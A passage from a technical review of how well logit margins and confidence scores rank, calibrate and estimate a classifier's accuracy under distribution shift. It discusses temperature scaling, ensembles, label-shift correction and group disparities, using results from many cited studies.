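| iWildCam, with new places | 10.0 | 10.1 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
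| Amazon, familiar users | 12.5 | 12.3 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Amazon, with new users | 14.2 | 14.0 | 1.83 | 1.88 |

On ImageNet, the margin did much better than confidence, especially among the highest-scoring predictions. With both kinds of shifted image included, the average error rate among these top predictions was 0.34% when ranked by margin and 5.21% when ranked by confidence. The geometric margin gave nearly the same results as the logit margin.

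However, the advantage existed before any shift. Over all coverage levels, it was 1.0 percentage point on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1.2 on corrupted ones. EVA's confidence was evidently a poor ranking score even without a shift, and by the lemma, a large enough rescaling of its logits would have closed the gap.

The margin's advantage over confidence disappeared on iWildCam and Amazon, where the two scores were about equal and confidence was often slightly better. The advantage also varied among ImageNet models. For one model, VOLO, the margin had the lower error rate at coverage of up to 10% (0.68% against 1.86% with both shifts), but confidence was slightly better over all coverage levels, at 10.5 against 10.6.

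Heng and Soh (2025) found a similar pattern in *Know When to Abstain*. For a version of CLIP, the area (lower is better) averaged 5.67 with the margin and 8.43 with confidence over seven ImageNet test sets, six of which included shifted images. On Amazon reviews from new users, confidence was slightly better, with an area of 13.9 compared with 14.1 for the margin.

They also proved when each score gives the best possible ranking. Confidence does so if, for every input, it equals the true chance that the prediction is right. The margin also does so if the classes below the top two together have far less probability than the runner-up. Reviews may violate this second condition, since three and five stars can both be plausible alternatives to a four-star prediction, but neither study tested whether that is why the margin lost its advantage.

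The area also depends on the model's accuracy, which a shift lowers, so Heng and Soh report a normalised version that is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For EVA's logit margin, it was 0.161 on ImageNet, 0.163 with corrupted images added and 0.197 with sketches added. By this measure, corruption barely affected the ranking. However, mixing clean and shifted images may make the score look too good, since corrupted images are misclassified more often and the score improves when the margin ranks them below clean ones.

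### Error ranking under corruption

Kalita and Singh tested clean images first and corrupted images separately. For the clean images, they took four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, kept their weights fixed, and trained a new final layer for each of four datasets. Over 48 runs, the AUROC for ranking right predictions above wrong ones was 0.876 for confidence and 0.874 for the margin. Both were highest on a set of everyday photographs, at 0.950, and lowest on retinal scans, at 0.778 for confidence and 0.773 for the margin. Rescaling the logits to improve calibration changed the AUROC of confidence by at most 0.001 on any dataset, so the problem the lemma describes had almost no effect here.

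Errors were harder to find among very confident predictions. When Kalita and Singh looked only at predictions with confidence of at least 0.90, the margin's AUROC was 0.773. Each run had only about 15 errors in this group.

Margins singled out wrong predictions less well on corrupted images. For the four networks on CIFAR-10, the margin's AUROC fell from 0.883 on clean images to 0.807 on images with six kinds of corruption at five severities. The AUROC for confidence fell from 0.883 to 0.815.

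On clean data, the consistency score from the previous section had an AUROC of 0.819 for identifying errors, lower than the margin's. Kalita and Singh explain this by comparing images with similar margins. Among these images, the six mild changes used to compute the score moved the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images by about the same amount, so the size of the movement identified errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

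Noise was an exception. In 14 other networks, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, average confidence on noisy images was 38 percentage points above accuracy. The margin's AUROC was 0.753, while a consistency score based only on a slight blur reached 0.878. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

An operator can't easily exploit this without knowing what kind of shift to expect. When Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence, how much consistency improved error ranking on noisy images depended on the labelled data they used for training.

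| Labelled data used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, with no noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

On blurred images, the full consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin. When the combination was trained without blurred images and then tested on them, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046. The blur check needs no training of its own, but choosing it requires knowing that noise is the problem.

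### How errors move away from the boundary

Rankings get worse when a shift moves some inputs far past the decision boundary to the wrong side. In a simple model of this effect, each prediction has a signed margin, which is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Before the shift, the signed margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The shift makes the inputs more variable, which raises the standard deviation to 2 but leaves the mean unchanged. The operator keeps accepting predictions with margins above 1.

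| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without abstention | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Average margin of wrong predictions | 0.37 | 1.05 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Share of predictions accepted | 84% | 76% |
| Errors among accepted predictions | 0.16% | 8.8% |

After the shift, ranking predictions by margin still singles out the wrong ones far better than chance. But errors among the model's answers become about 55 times as common, and the abstention rate gives little sign of this because it rises only slightly.

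Liang and colleagues ran a similar simulation with four overlapping groups of points in two dimensions. When they moved each coordinate at random by up to 0.5, most errors remained near the boundaries, and the margin was still the best score. With movements of up to 2, the groups were thoroughly mixed, and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. They consider this less worrying because nobody should deploy such an inaccurate classifier.

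Confident errors also appear in real data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines models for Earth-observation images under shifts such as image corruption. For an average of 9.9% of test images across 15 models, the features moved a long way and the model made a confident but wrong prediction. The share was 14% for models pretrained on Earth-observation data and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Confidence was related to correctness on clean images, but under shift it was no longer a reliable way to choose which predictions a person should check.

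Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure such failures against ideal selection, which accepts all correct predictions before any incorrect one. For a model with accuracy a, an ideal selector makes no errors up to coverage a. At higher coverage c, its accuracy is a/c. With ideal selection, a model with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of inputs without error, or 90% of them with an accuracy of 0.8/0.9, about 89%. In the simple model above, an ideal selector would make no errors at the coverage shown, before or after the shift, so the gap from ideal selection grows from 0.16 to 8.8 percentage points.

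Rabanser and Papernot found that this gap also grew in their experiments as shifts became more severe. They proved that the gap is at most the sum of five terms, which reflect ambiguous labels, the model's limited ability to learn the task, errors in the ranking, chance variation in a finite test set, and practical imperfections, including shift. No score can close the part of the gap caused by ambiguous labels, because even the best possible classifier will sometimes get those examples wrong.

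A better score can reduce only the ranking term. Many calibration methods cannot improve the ranking because they apply the same increasing function to every score, which preserves the order. Rabanser and Papernot recommend scores that draw on more information, such as the model's internal features or the predictions of several models.

### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

The average over a dataset can hide groups for which the margin is misleading. In the bell-curve model with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the odds that a prediction with margin m is right are

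exp(2μm/σ²) to 1.

If μ is positive, the model is right more than half the time, and a larger margin makes a correct prediction more likely. If μ is negative, the model is wrong more than half the time, and a larger margin makes an error more likely, so abstaining on small margins lowers accuracy.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) proved in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that a model's accuracy without abstention determines whether raising the margin threshold always raises or always lowers accuracy on the remaining predictions. The result holds when the distribution of signed margins is symmetric and meets a condition on its shape.

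They then tested models on five datasets with known shortcuts. In one, a set of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to detect tubes and other devices instead, and then fail on patients who have fluid but no device. These patients matter most because they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but its effect on the least accurate group varied:

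- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour and gender was the shortcut, the group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- On the chest X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The next-worst group improved from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

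Some widening might be expected, because a group with more errors has more to remove. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each model with a hypothetical selector that kept the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but chose them at random, regardless of group. The real models did substantially worse than this selector on the least accurate group, where their confident errors were concentrated.

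This matters under shift because a new population may contain more people from such a group. If a hospital uses the X-ray model mainly on untreated patients, that group's results apply to most of its patients. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they trained the model to be similarly accurate on all of them. That training method needs group labels, which developers do not always have.

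### Comparing an input with past errors

Heng and Soh offer an alternative to margins that compares each input with examples the model has classified correctly and incorrectly. They start with the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), which measures how much more common an input like x is among correct predictions than among incorrect ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score accepts fewer incorrect predictions while rejecting the same share of correct ones.

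The ratio ranks inputs by their chance of being classified correctly. If the model's overall accuracy is a, then

odds of being right = p_c(x)/p_w(x) × a/(1 − a).

Suppose a given margin is 4 times as common among correct predictions as among wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, the odds that a prediction with that margin is correct are 16 to 1. If a shift lowers accuracy to 50% but leaves the ratio at 4, the odds fall to 4 to 1. The drop in accuracy raises the error rate at every margin threshold but doesn't affect how well margins rank predictions. The ranking gets worse only if the shift also changes which margins have the higher ratios.

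Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it from the network's features. One version, called Δ-KNN, works as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled training examples and store the features of those it classifies rightly and wrongly in two separate sets.
2. For a new input, find its nearest neighbours in each set, typically 25 to 50 of them.
3. Take the average logarithm of the distance to the wrong neighbours and subtract the same average for the right neighbours. A high score means that the input is closer to past successes than to past errors.

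Another version, Δ-MDS, fits bell-shaped distributions to the two sets instead of searching for neighbours. Heng and Soh prove that the scores are optimal under assumptions that a real network may not satisfy. For a version of Δ-KNN, for example, the proof assumes unlimited examples.

These scores alone did not beat the logit margin on average, but combining them with the margin worked best on images. For the CLIP model, the average area under the risk-coverage curve was 5.89 for Δ-KNN, 5.67 for the margin and 5.01 for a weighted sum of the two. For EVA, the margin averaged 4.11 and its combination with Δ-MDS averaged 3.86. On Amazon reviews with new users, the best combination used confidence instead of the margin and reached 13.6, compared with 13.9 for confidence alone.

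The improvement depends on having labelled data that includes some of the model's errors. For CLIP on ImageNet, the margin alone scored 4.83. Combining it with Δ-KNN lowered this to 3.98 with the full set of labelled examples, 4.58 with 1% of them, and 4.81 with 0.1%. The labelled examples also come from before the shift, so they can miss new kinds of error.

### Inputs from unknown classes

To detect inputs from classes the model does not know, researchers often use scores that reflect the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. The maximum logit is simply the largest one. The energy score is

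log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …),

which equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the confidence. For the photograph with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, the maximum logit is 4.0 and the energy score is about 4.2.

These scores rest on the idea that familiar inputs produce large logits. An unfamiliar photograph with logits of −2.0, −3.5 and −5.5 would have the same margin and confidence as the earlier photograph, so only the maximum logit and the energy score would distinguish the two.

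In Liang and colleagues' test on ImageNet and OpenImage-O, however, the maximum logit and energy scores were both worse than the margin at selecting predictions. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 14.9 for the maximum logit and 18.1 for energy, against 11.7 for the margin. A score based on the nearest training examples did slightly better than the margin, at 10.8, but worse when the test included only known classes.

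A score that detects unknown classes well can still be a poor guide to which predictions to accept. Liang and colleagues compared the margin with ViM, a score that measures how far an input's features depart from the main patterns in the training data. On another set of images from unknown classes, ViM separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.765 for the margin. But the margin gave the better risk-coverage curve, because ViM was worse at separating right from wrong predictions on the known classes. A strict ViM threshold therefore rejected many known images that the model had classified correctly.

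The difficulty of detection also depends on how unfamiliar the images are. Kalita and Singh mixed CIFAR-10 test images with either photographs of house numbers or images from CIFAR-100, which has different everyday classes. Confidence separated out the house numbers with an AUROC of 0.890 and the CIFAR-100 images with 0.853, and energy was within 0.001 of both figures. A consistency check using slight noise reached 0.910 on the house numbers but only 0.846 on CIFAR-100. They had not predicted the check's result on the house numbers.

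The assumption that familiar inputs have larger logits can be false for other kinds of model. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that use CT scans to predict how long cancer patients will survive or remain free of recurrence. The shift was in scanner settings, such as exposure time, not in the classes. They trained 16 models, one for each combination of four settings and four outcomes, and tested whether standard scores could be used to distinguish 100 scans with familiar settings from 100 with unfamiliar ones.

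Averaged over the 16 models, the AUROC was 0.43 for energy, 0.45 for the maximum logit and 0.52 for confidence. Energy and the maximum logit did worse than chance because unfamiliar scans tended to receive scores indicating greater familiarity than the familiar scans did. In these models, the logits describe risk over a series of time intervals. Most patients survive the early intervals, so training pushes the corresponding logits far below zero. On unfamiliar scans, the models tended to predict a higher risk, which raised the logits towards zero.

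Zhao and colleagues got better results from a score that adds up how far a patient's predicted risk exceeds the training average in each interval, but its average AUROC was still only 0.58. More importantly, across the 16 models, how well this score detected a shift, as measured by AUROC, was almost unrelated to how much predictive accuracy was lost (rank correlation 0.05). A change in slice thickness, for instance, reduced the share of patient pairs that one model ranked correctly by survival only from 65.8% to 65.7%, while a change in exposure time reduced the corresponding share from 89.1% to 59.3% for a model that predicted when cancer would spread to distant parts of the body.

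## Does a large margin mean a high chance of being right?

A large margin means a high chance of being right only if someone has calibrated the margins against error rates on the kind of inputs the model now receives. The previous section covered only whether wrong predictions rank below right ones by margin. An operator deciding whether to act on a prediction with a margin of 3 needs to know how likely it is to be right, and the same ranking can occur with many different probabilities.

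### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

With two classes, a logit margin of m means the model's predicted odds for its answer are exp(m) to 1. A margin of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, or a confidence of 0.95.

Suppose the true odds at margin m are only exp(m/2). Predictions with a margin of 3 are then right 82% of the time instead of 95%, and those with a margin of 6 are right 95% of the time instead of 99.8%. A larger margin still means a better chance of being right, so no other ranking based on the margin alone would be better. Dividing every logit by 2 would also correct the probabilities.

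A shift can change how much a model's logits must be scaled for its confidence to match its accuracy. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, the odds of being right are exp(2μm/σ²). Before the shift, with μ = 2 and σ = 1, the odds are exp(4m), so a prediction with a margin of 1 is right 98% of the time. After the shift, with σ = 2, the odds are exp(m), and a prediction with the same margin is right 73% of the time. A developer who had calibrated the model before the shift would have multiplied its logits by 4, so its confidence would still be 98%. In groups where μ is negative, the model is wrong more than half the time, and no positive multiplier can make its confidence correct.

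### Temperature scaling

The standard way to fix the scale is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularised in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax, and leaves the decision the same on every input. With T = 2, the confidence for the cat photograph with logits 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5 falls from 0.80 to 0.61.

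To choose T, a developer runs the trained network on labelled examples held out from training, then picks the value that minimises the average loss. Fitting takes a fraction of a second because T is a single number. Guo and colleagues reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% this way, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%.

Their networks were overconfident, probably because training continues after a network has classified nearly all its training examples correctly. From then on, the network can reduce the training loss by raising its confidence. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in newer models, including a vision transformer. Calibration error on familiar data reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For a 50-layer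 network on CIFAR-10, the minimum came at epoch 60 of 200.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, at the fitted temperature T, the average loss on the calibration examples equals the average loss one would expect if the model's probabilities were true. This equality holds only on average over those examples and implies nothing about other inputs. The method also fails if the calibration set happens to contain no errors, because the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero and every confidence approaches 1. A model that is 98% accurate has about a 36% chance of making no errors on 50 examples. A developer can guard against this by forbidding temperatures below 1, but then the method can't correct a model whose confidence is too low.

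Guo and colleagues stated that they assume the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution. This assumption matters because the right temperature can change when the distribution shifts. In the bell-curve model, it was 0.25 before the shift and 1 after it.

### What happened to calibration under corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large test of calibration under shift. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of corruption at five intensities. They fitted temperatures on clean images and compared the results with two methods that average several predictions:

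- An **ensemble** averages the probabilities of separately trained networks, ten in this case.
- **Dropout** switches off random parts of one network and averages over many runs, here 128.

The table gives the calibration error across the corrupted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had errors above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
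|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but it left large errors under the worse corruptions. Ensembles did best there, probably because networks that make the same predictions on familiar images often make different ones on unfamiliar images. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and another gives "dog" 0.95, their average gives each class about 0.5. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

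Averaging takes more computation than fitting a temperature. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and storage of one, although Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit with five. Dropout needs no extra storage but requires running the network many times per image.

In one test, they trained a network on 37 million examples to predict clicks on advertisements and simulated a shift by replacing some of the input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113.

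### Newer image models

Some newer image models are instead underconfident on familiar data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older designs with three newer ones on ImageNet and found this fault in the newer ones. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the errors to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer.

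Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly offset the newer models' underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs that other researchers later collected using ImageNet's original procedure, the newer models' calibration error was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet, while the older models' error was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

Correcting underconfidence on familiar images can therefore make a model overconfident on shifted ones. Suppose a model's confidence on familiar images averages 76% and its accuracy is 85%, and a temperature below 1 raises its average confidence to 85%. On badly corrupted images, its uncorrected confidence might average 55%, with an accuracy of 53%. If the same temperature raises that average to 65%, the model becomes overconfident by 12 percentage points instead of 2. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of harm in a version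 of EVA, one of the image models from the previous section. Temperature scaling increased its calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth.

These results do not show that newer designs stay well calibrated under shift in general. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and another newer model on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose as corruption made the models less accurate. They attribute the better results on ImageNet to training on vast numbers of similar photographs, not to the designs. Some networks also remain severely overconfident, such as the CIFAR-10 models in the previous section when tested on noisy images.

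The broadest comparison of remedies covers real shifts, such as new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single models, the most effective remedy was to add a few unrelated images to the calibration set. Even for medical tasks, they used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. Plain temperature scaling fitted this way did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifts.

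The drawback was worse calibration on familiar data for several tasks. This comes from using one temperature for both kinds of input, since a value that suits shifted images may make the model underconfident on familiar ones.

Ensembles of three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues found it better to fit an ordinary temperature to each model before averaging, and adding the texture photographs often worsened calibration. Fitting one temperature after averaging gave better calibration on familiar data for most tasks but worse calibration under shift. Ensembles of models adapted from large pretrained ones gave the best results overall. A developer who cannot refit a temperature can instead discourage extreme probabilities during training. On two of the tasks, combining two such training methods halved the calibration error under shift, but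 the combination also often worsened calibration on familiar data.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks become almost certain of their answers on inputs very far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from piecewise-linear units. The most common such unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

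The proof follows an input x as we multiply it by a growing number α:

1. **The network is linear in pieces.** As long as the same units stay on and the same units stay off, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each on-off pattern applies within one region of the input space, and there are finitely many regions.
2. **The ray ends up in one region.** Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it can't return. The ray can therefore change regions only a finite number of times, and beyond some distance it stays in the same one forever.
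3. **The margin grows with distance.** In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The lead of class k over class j is α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ), which grows without limit if vₖ·x is larger than vⱼ·x.
4. **Confidence approaches 1.** Softmax depends on exp(−lead) for each rival class, and all these terms shrink towards zero.

The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest value of vₖ·x. If no two classes have the same weights in any region, such ties occur only for a negligible set of directions. In a two-class case with a margin of 2α, the confidence is 0.88 at α = 1 and 0.99995 at α = 5. There may be no training data near the point at α = 5, and that point may not belong to either class.

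Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger α. With T = 10, the margin in the example becomes 0.2α, and the confidence reaches 0.99995 at α = 50 instead of α = 5. Rejecting inputs with small margins does not help either, because these margins are large.

The theorem does not cover transformers, because attention is not piecewise linear. It also does not apply directly to images, because their colour values have a fixed range, so no image can be arbitrarily far away. But Hein and colleagues found similar behaviour within the valid range. They multiplied images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. When they cut the colour values back to the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images.

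Radial basis function networks avoid the problem of large margins far from the training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γd²), where d is the distance to one training example. If γd² is at least 10 for every training example, no term exceeds 0.00005. Even if the weights of two classes differ by 100 in total, their logits then differ by less than 0.005, and the probabilities are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues described proving the same property for a class of ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

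They also trained ordinary networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, which made up half of each training batch. A stronger version first used a 40-step search to replace each noise image with a nearby one on which the network was as confident as possible. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise images | Noise images with search |
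|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Test error barely changed, at 8.9% with ordinary training and 8.4% with the search. The main drawback was computation, with the search needing about as much as adversarial training. But neither version reduced confidence on the CIFAR-100 images, which show unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs. The theorem also still applied. Multiplying noise images by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

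### When class frequencies change

Unlike most shifts, label shift has an exact correction. If the logits are calibrated for the training population, the difference between two of them has two parts:

z₁ − z₂ = ln(how much more common such an image is in class 1 than in class 2) + ln(frequency of class 1 / frequency of class 2).

Label shift leaves the first part unchanged. To update the second, we add ln(new frequency / old frequency) to the logit of each class.

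The retinal scans that Kalita and Singh studied provide an example.

| Class | Training frequency | Test frequency | Change to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.472 | 0.25 | −0.64 |
| Abnormal blood vessels | 0.344 | 0.25 | −0.32 |
| Swelling from diabetes | 0.105 | 0.25 | +0.87 |
| Drusen | 0.080 | 0.25 | +1.14 |

The logit for drusen rises by ln(0.472/0.080), or about 1.78, relative to the logit for normal. If a scan has a margin of 1.5 in favour of normal, with drusen second, then drusen leads by about 0.3 after the correction. Counting only these two classes, the probability that the scan is normal falls from 0.82 to 0.43.

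Kalita and Singh applied this correction to 33 trained networks. Accuracy was 0.264 below the average consistency score before the correction and 0.162 below it afterwards, so the gap shrank by about 40%. The share of drusen scans that the networks recognised rose from 14% to 53%.

This result used the true test frequencies, which an operator may not know. An operator can estimate them without labels by correcting the model's probabilities with a first guess, averaging the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeating. With frequencies estimated by this kind of method, the gap shrank only to 0.224, a recovery of about 15%.

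Class frequencies explained only part of the gap. On other scans with the same class frequencies as the training data, the gap nearly disappeared for networks that Kalita and Singh had fully retrained on retinal scans, but it remained at roughly 0.10 to 0.13 for networks in which they had trained only the final layer.

To test whether unequal class frequencies alone could cause stable errors, researchers removed 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the CIFAR-10 training data. The resulting networks recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in a balanced test set, yet on average 82% of the mild changes to these images left the networks' decisions unchanged. The gap between accuracy and consistency grew from 0.060 to 0.175, and correcting the frequencies reduced it to 0.083.

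The frequency correction adds a different constant to each class's logit, so it can change the decision. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it never changes which class has the largest logit. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property.

A developer can combine the two methods, but the order matters. Suppose a network's logits are twice as large as they should be, so its margin for normal over drusen is 3.0 instead of 1.5. Subtracting 1.78 from 3.0 leaves normal ahead by about 1.2, but subtracting it from the correct margin of 1.5 would put drusen ahead. The developer should therefore fit the temperature on data with the old frequencies before adding the constants for the new ones.

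### When to read a margin as a probability

An operator can read a margin as a probability after fitting its scale on labelled examples from the current population. With more than two classes, the conversion must use all the logits. If only the class frequencies have changed since the fit, and the new ones are known, correcting for them is enough. For other shifts, the operator cannot tell from the old population's data which scale is right, or even whether confidence should go up or down.

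A fairly small labelled sample can reveal serious overconfidence. Suppose an operator checks 200 predictions with a confidence of about 0.90 and finds that 150 are right. The measured accuracy is 75%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the model is clearly overconfident on these inputs. Refitting the temperature could lower the confidence to 0.75, but this would still be an average. If half of the predictions came from a clinic where the model is right 95% of the time and half from one where it is right 55% of the time, 0.75 would be too low for the first clinic and too high for the second.

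## Can margins on unlabelled data reveal how accurate a model will be?

An operator who has a model, a labelled calibration set from the old source and many unlabelled new inputs can use the model's confidence on the new inputs to estimate its overall accuracy on them. On many standard tests, this estimate is within a few percentage points of the true accuracy, but it can miss a large drop when a shift in the data makes the model more confident in its errors.

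### Three estimates from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, compared several estimates, including three that use only the model's confidence:

- **Average confidence** takes the mean confidence on the new data as the accuracy.
- **Difference of confidences** starts from the accuracy on the calibration set and subtracts the fall in mean confidence between the calibration set and the new data.
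- **Average thresholded confidence** finds the cut-off below which the share of calibration examples equals the error rate on that set. The share of new inputs below the same cut-off is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of the calibration photographs, with a mean confidence of 0.93, and its mean confidence on photographs from a new camera is 0.85. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 85% on the new photographs. Difference of confidences subtracts the 8-point fall in mean confidence from the calibration accuracy of 90%, which gives 82%. The thresholded method sets its cut-off so that the share of calibration photographs below it equals the error rate, 10%. If that cut-off is a confidence of 0.62, and 25% of the new photographs fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

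The model may classify some photographs below the cut-off correctly and misclassify some above it. Of 1,000 calibration photographs, the 100 below the cut-off might include 60 errors and 40 correct predictions, with the other 40 errors above it. The estimate is still exact because the 40 correct predictions below the cut-off offset the 40 errors above it. It stays exact on new data as long as these two groups are equal in size.

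A developer could use the logit margin in place of confidence. With two classes, neither this substitution nor temperature scaling changes the estimate, because both keep the inputs in the same order.

The table gives the mean gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after temperature scaling on the old data. The "disagreement" column uses a method without margins. It trains two networks that differ only in their random choices and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs on which they disagree.

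| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, newly collected or redrawn images | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews, new users | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
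| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row. Its estimates were still off by 14.5 points on average in the last row, where the classes were the same as in training but contained kinds of plant or animal the model had never seen.

Kalita and Singh found a similar ordering in 2026 with four networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The mean error was 0.049 for thresholded confidence and 0.091 for average confidence. When they applied the threshold to their consistency score instead of confidence, the error rose to 0.124.

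### Newer methods based on logits

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that temperature scaling, difference of confidences and the threshold method can all be fitted by adjusting one number until the estimated accuracy on the calibration set equals the true accuracy. Fitting a single number can leave opposite errors in different classes undetected. For example, models trained mostly on healthy patients tend to be overconfident when they predict "healthy" and underconfident when they predict "ill".

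Suppose a model predicts "healthy" in 90% of cases, with a mean confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 94%, and "ill" in the other 10%, with a mean confidence of 62% and an accuracy of 80%. Its overall mean confidence and accuracy are both 92.6%, so it seems well calibrated. If half of its predictions at a new hospital are "ill", and each kind of prediction has the same mean confidence and accuracy as before, its overall mean confidence falls to 79% but its accuracy falls only to 87%.

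Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate calibration parameter for each class and combine several confidence scores. Over six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report that this cut estimation error, compared with earlier methods, by 43% on real-world classification and by more than half on tasks where the model labels every pixel of a medical image. Calibrating each class also lets them estimate other quantities, such as the share of ill patients the model detects.

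*ALSA* (2025) uses logits directly instead of applying softmax, which keeps only the differences between them and loses their overall size. It compares new inputs with reference points, or anchors, in logit space. Its accuracy estimates were better than those of earlier methods on image, text and graph data. The size of the logits helps only if it relates to accuracy on the new data much as it did on the original data. The cancer models discussed earlier show that such relations can change, since their logits rose on unfamiliar scans.

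### When a shift inflates confidence

When a model is overconfident, its average confidence overestimates its accuracy. The gap was 38 percentage points on the noisy CIFAR-10 images discussed earlier.

The thresholded method can also fail, as the earlier bell-curve model of signed margins shows. The error rate before the shift is 2.3%, so the cut-off is a margin of about 0.21, below which 2.3% of predictions fall. The shift doubles the spread of the margins and puts 5.0% of predictions below the cut-off, so the estimated accuracy is 95.0%, but the true accuracy is 84.1%. If the developer calibrated the model before the shift, average confidence and difference of confidences both give 95.8%. All three estimates fall slightly, which might reassure an operator who expected a small decline. Most of the new errors lie too far beyond the boundary for any of the methods to detect.

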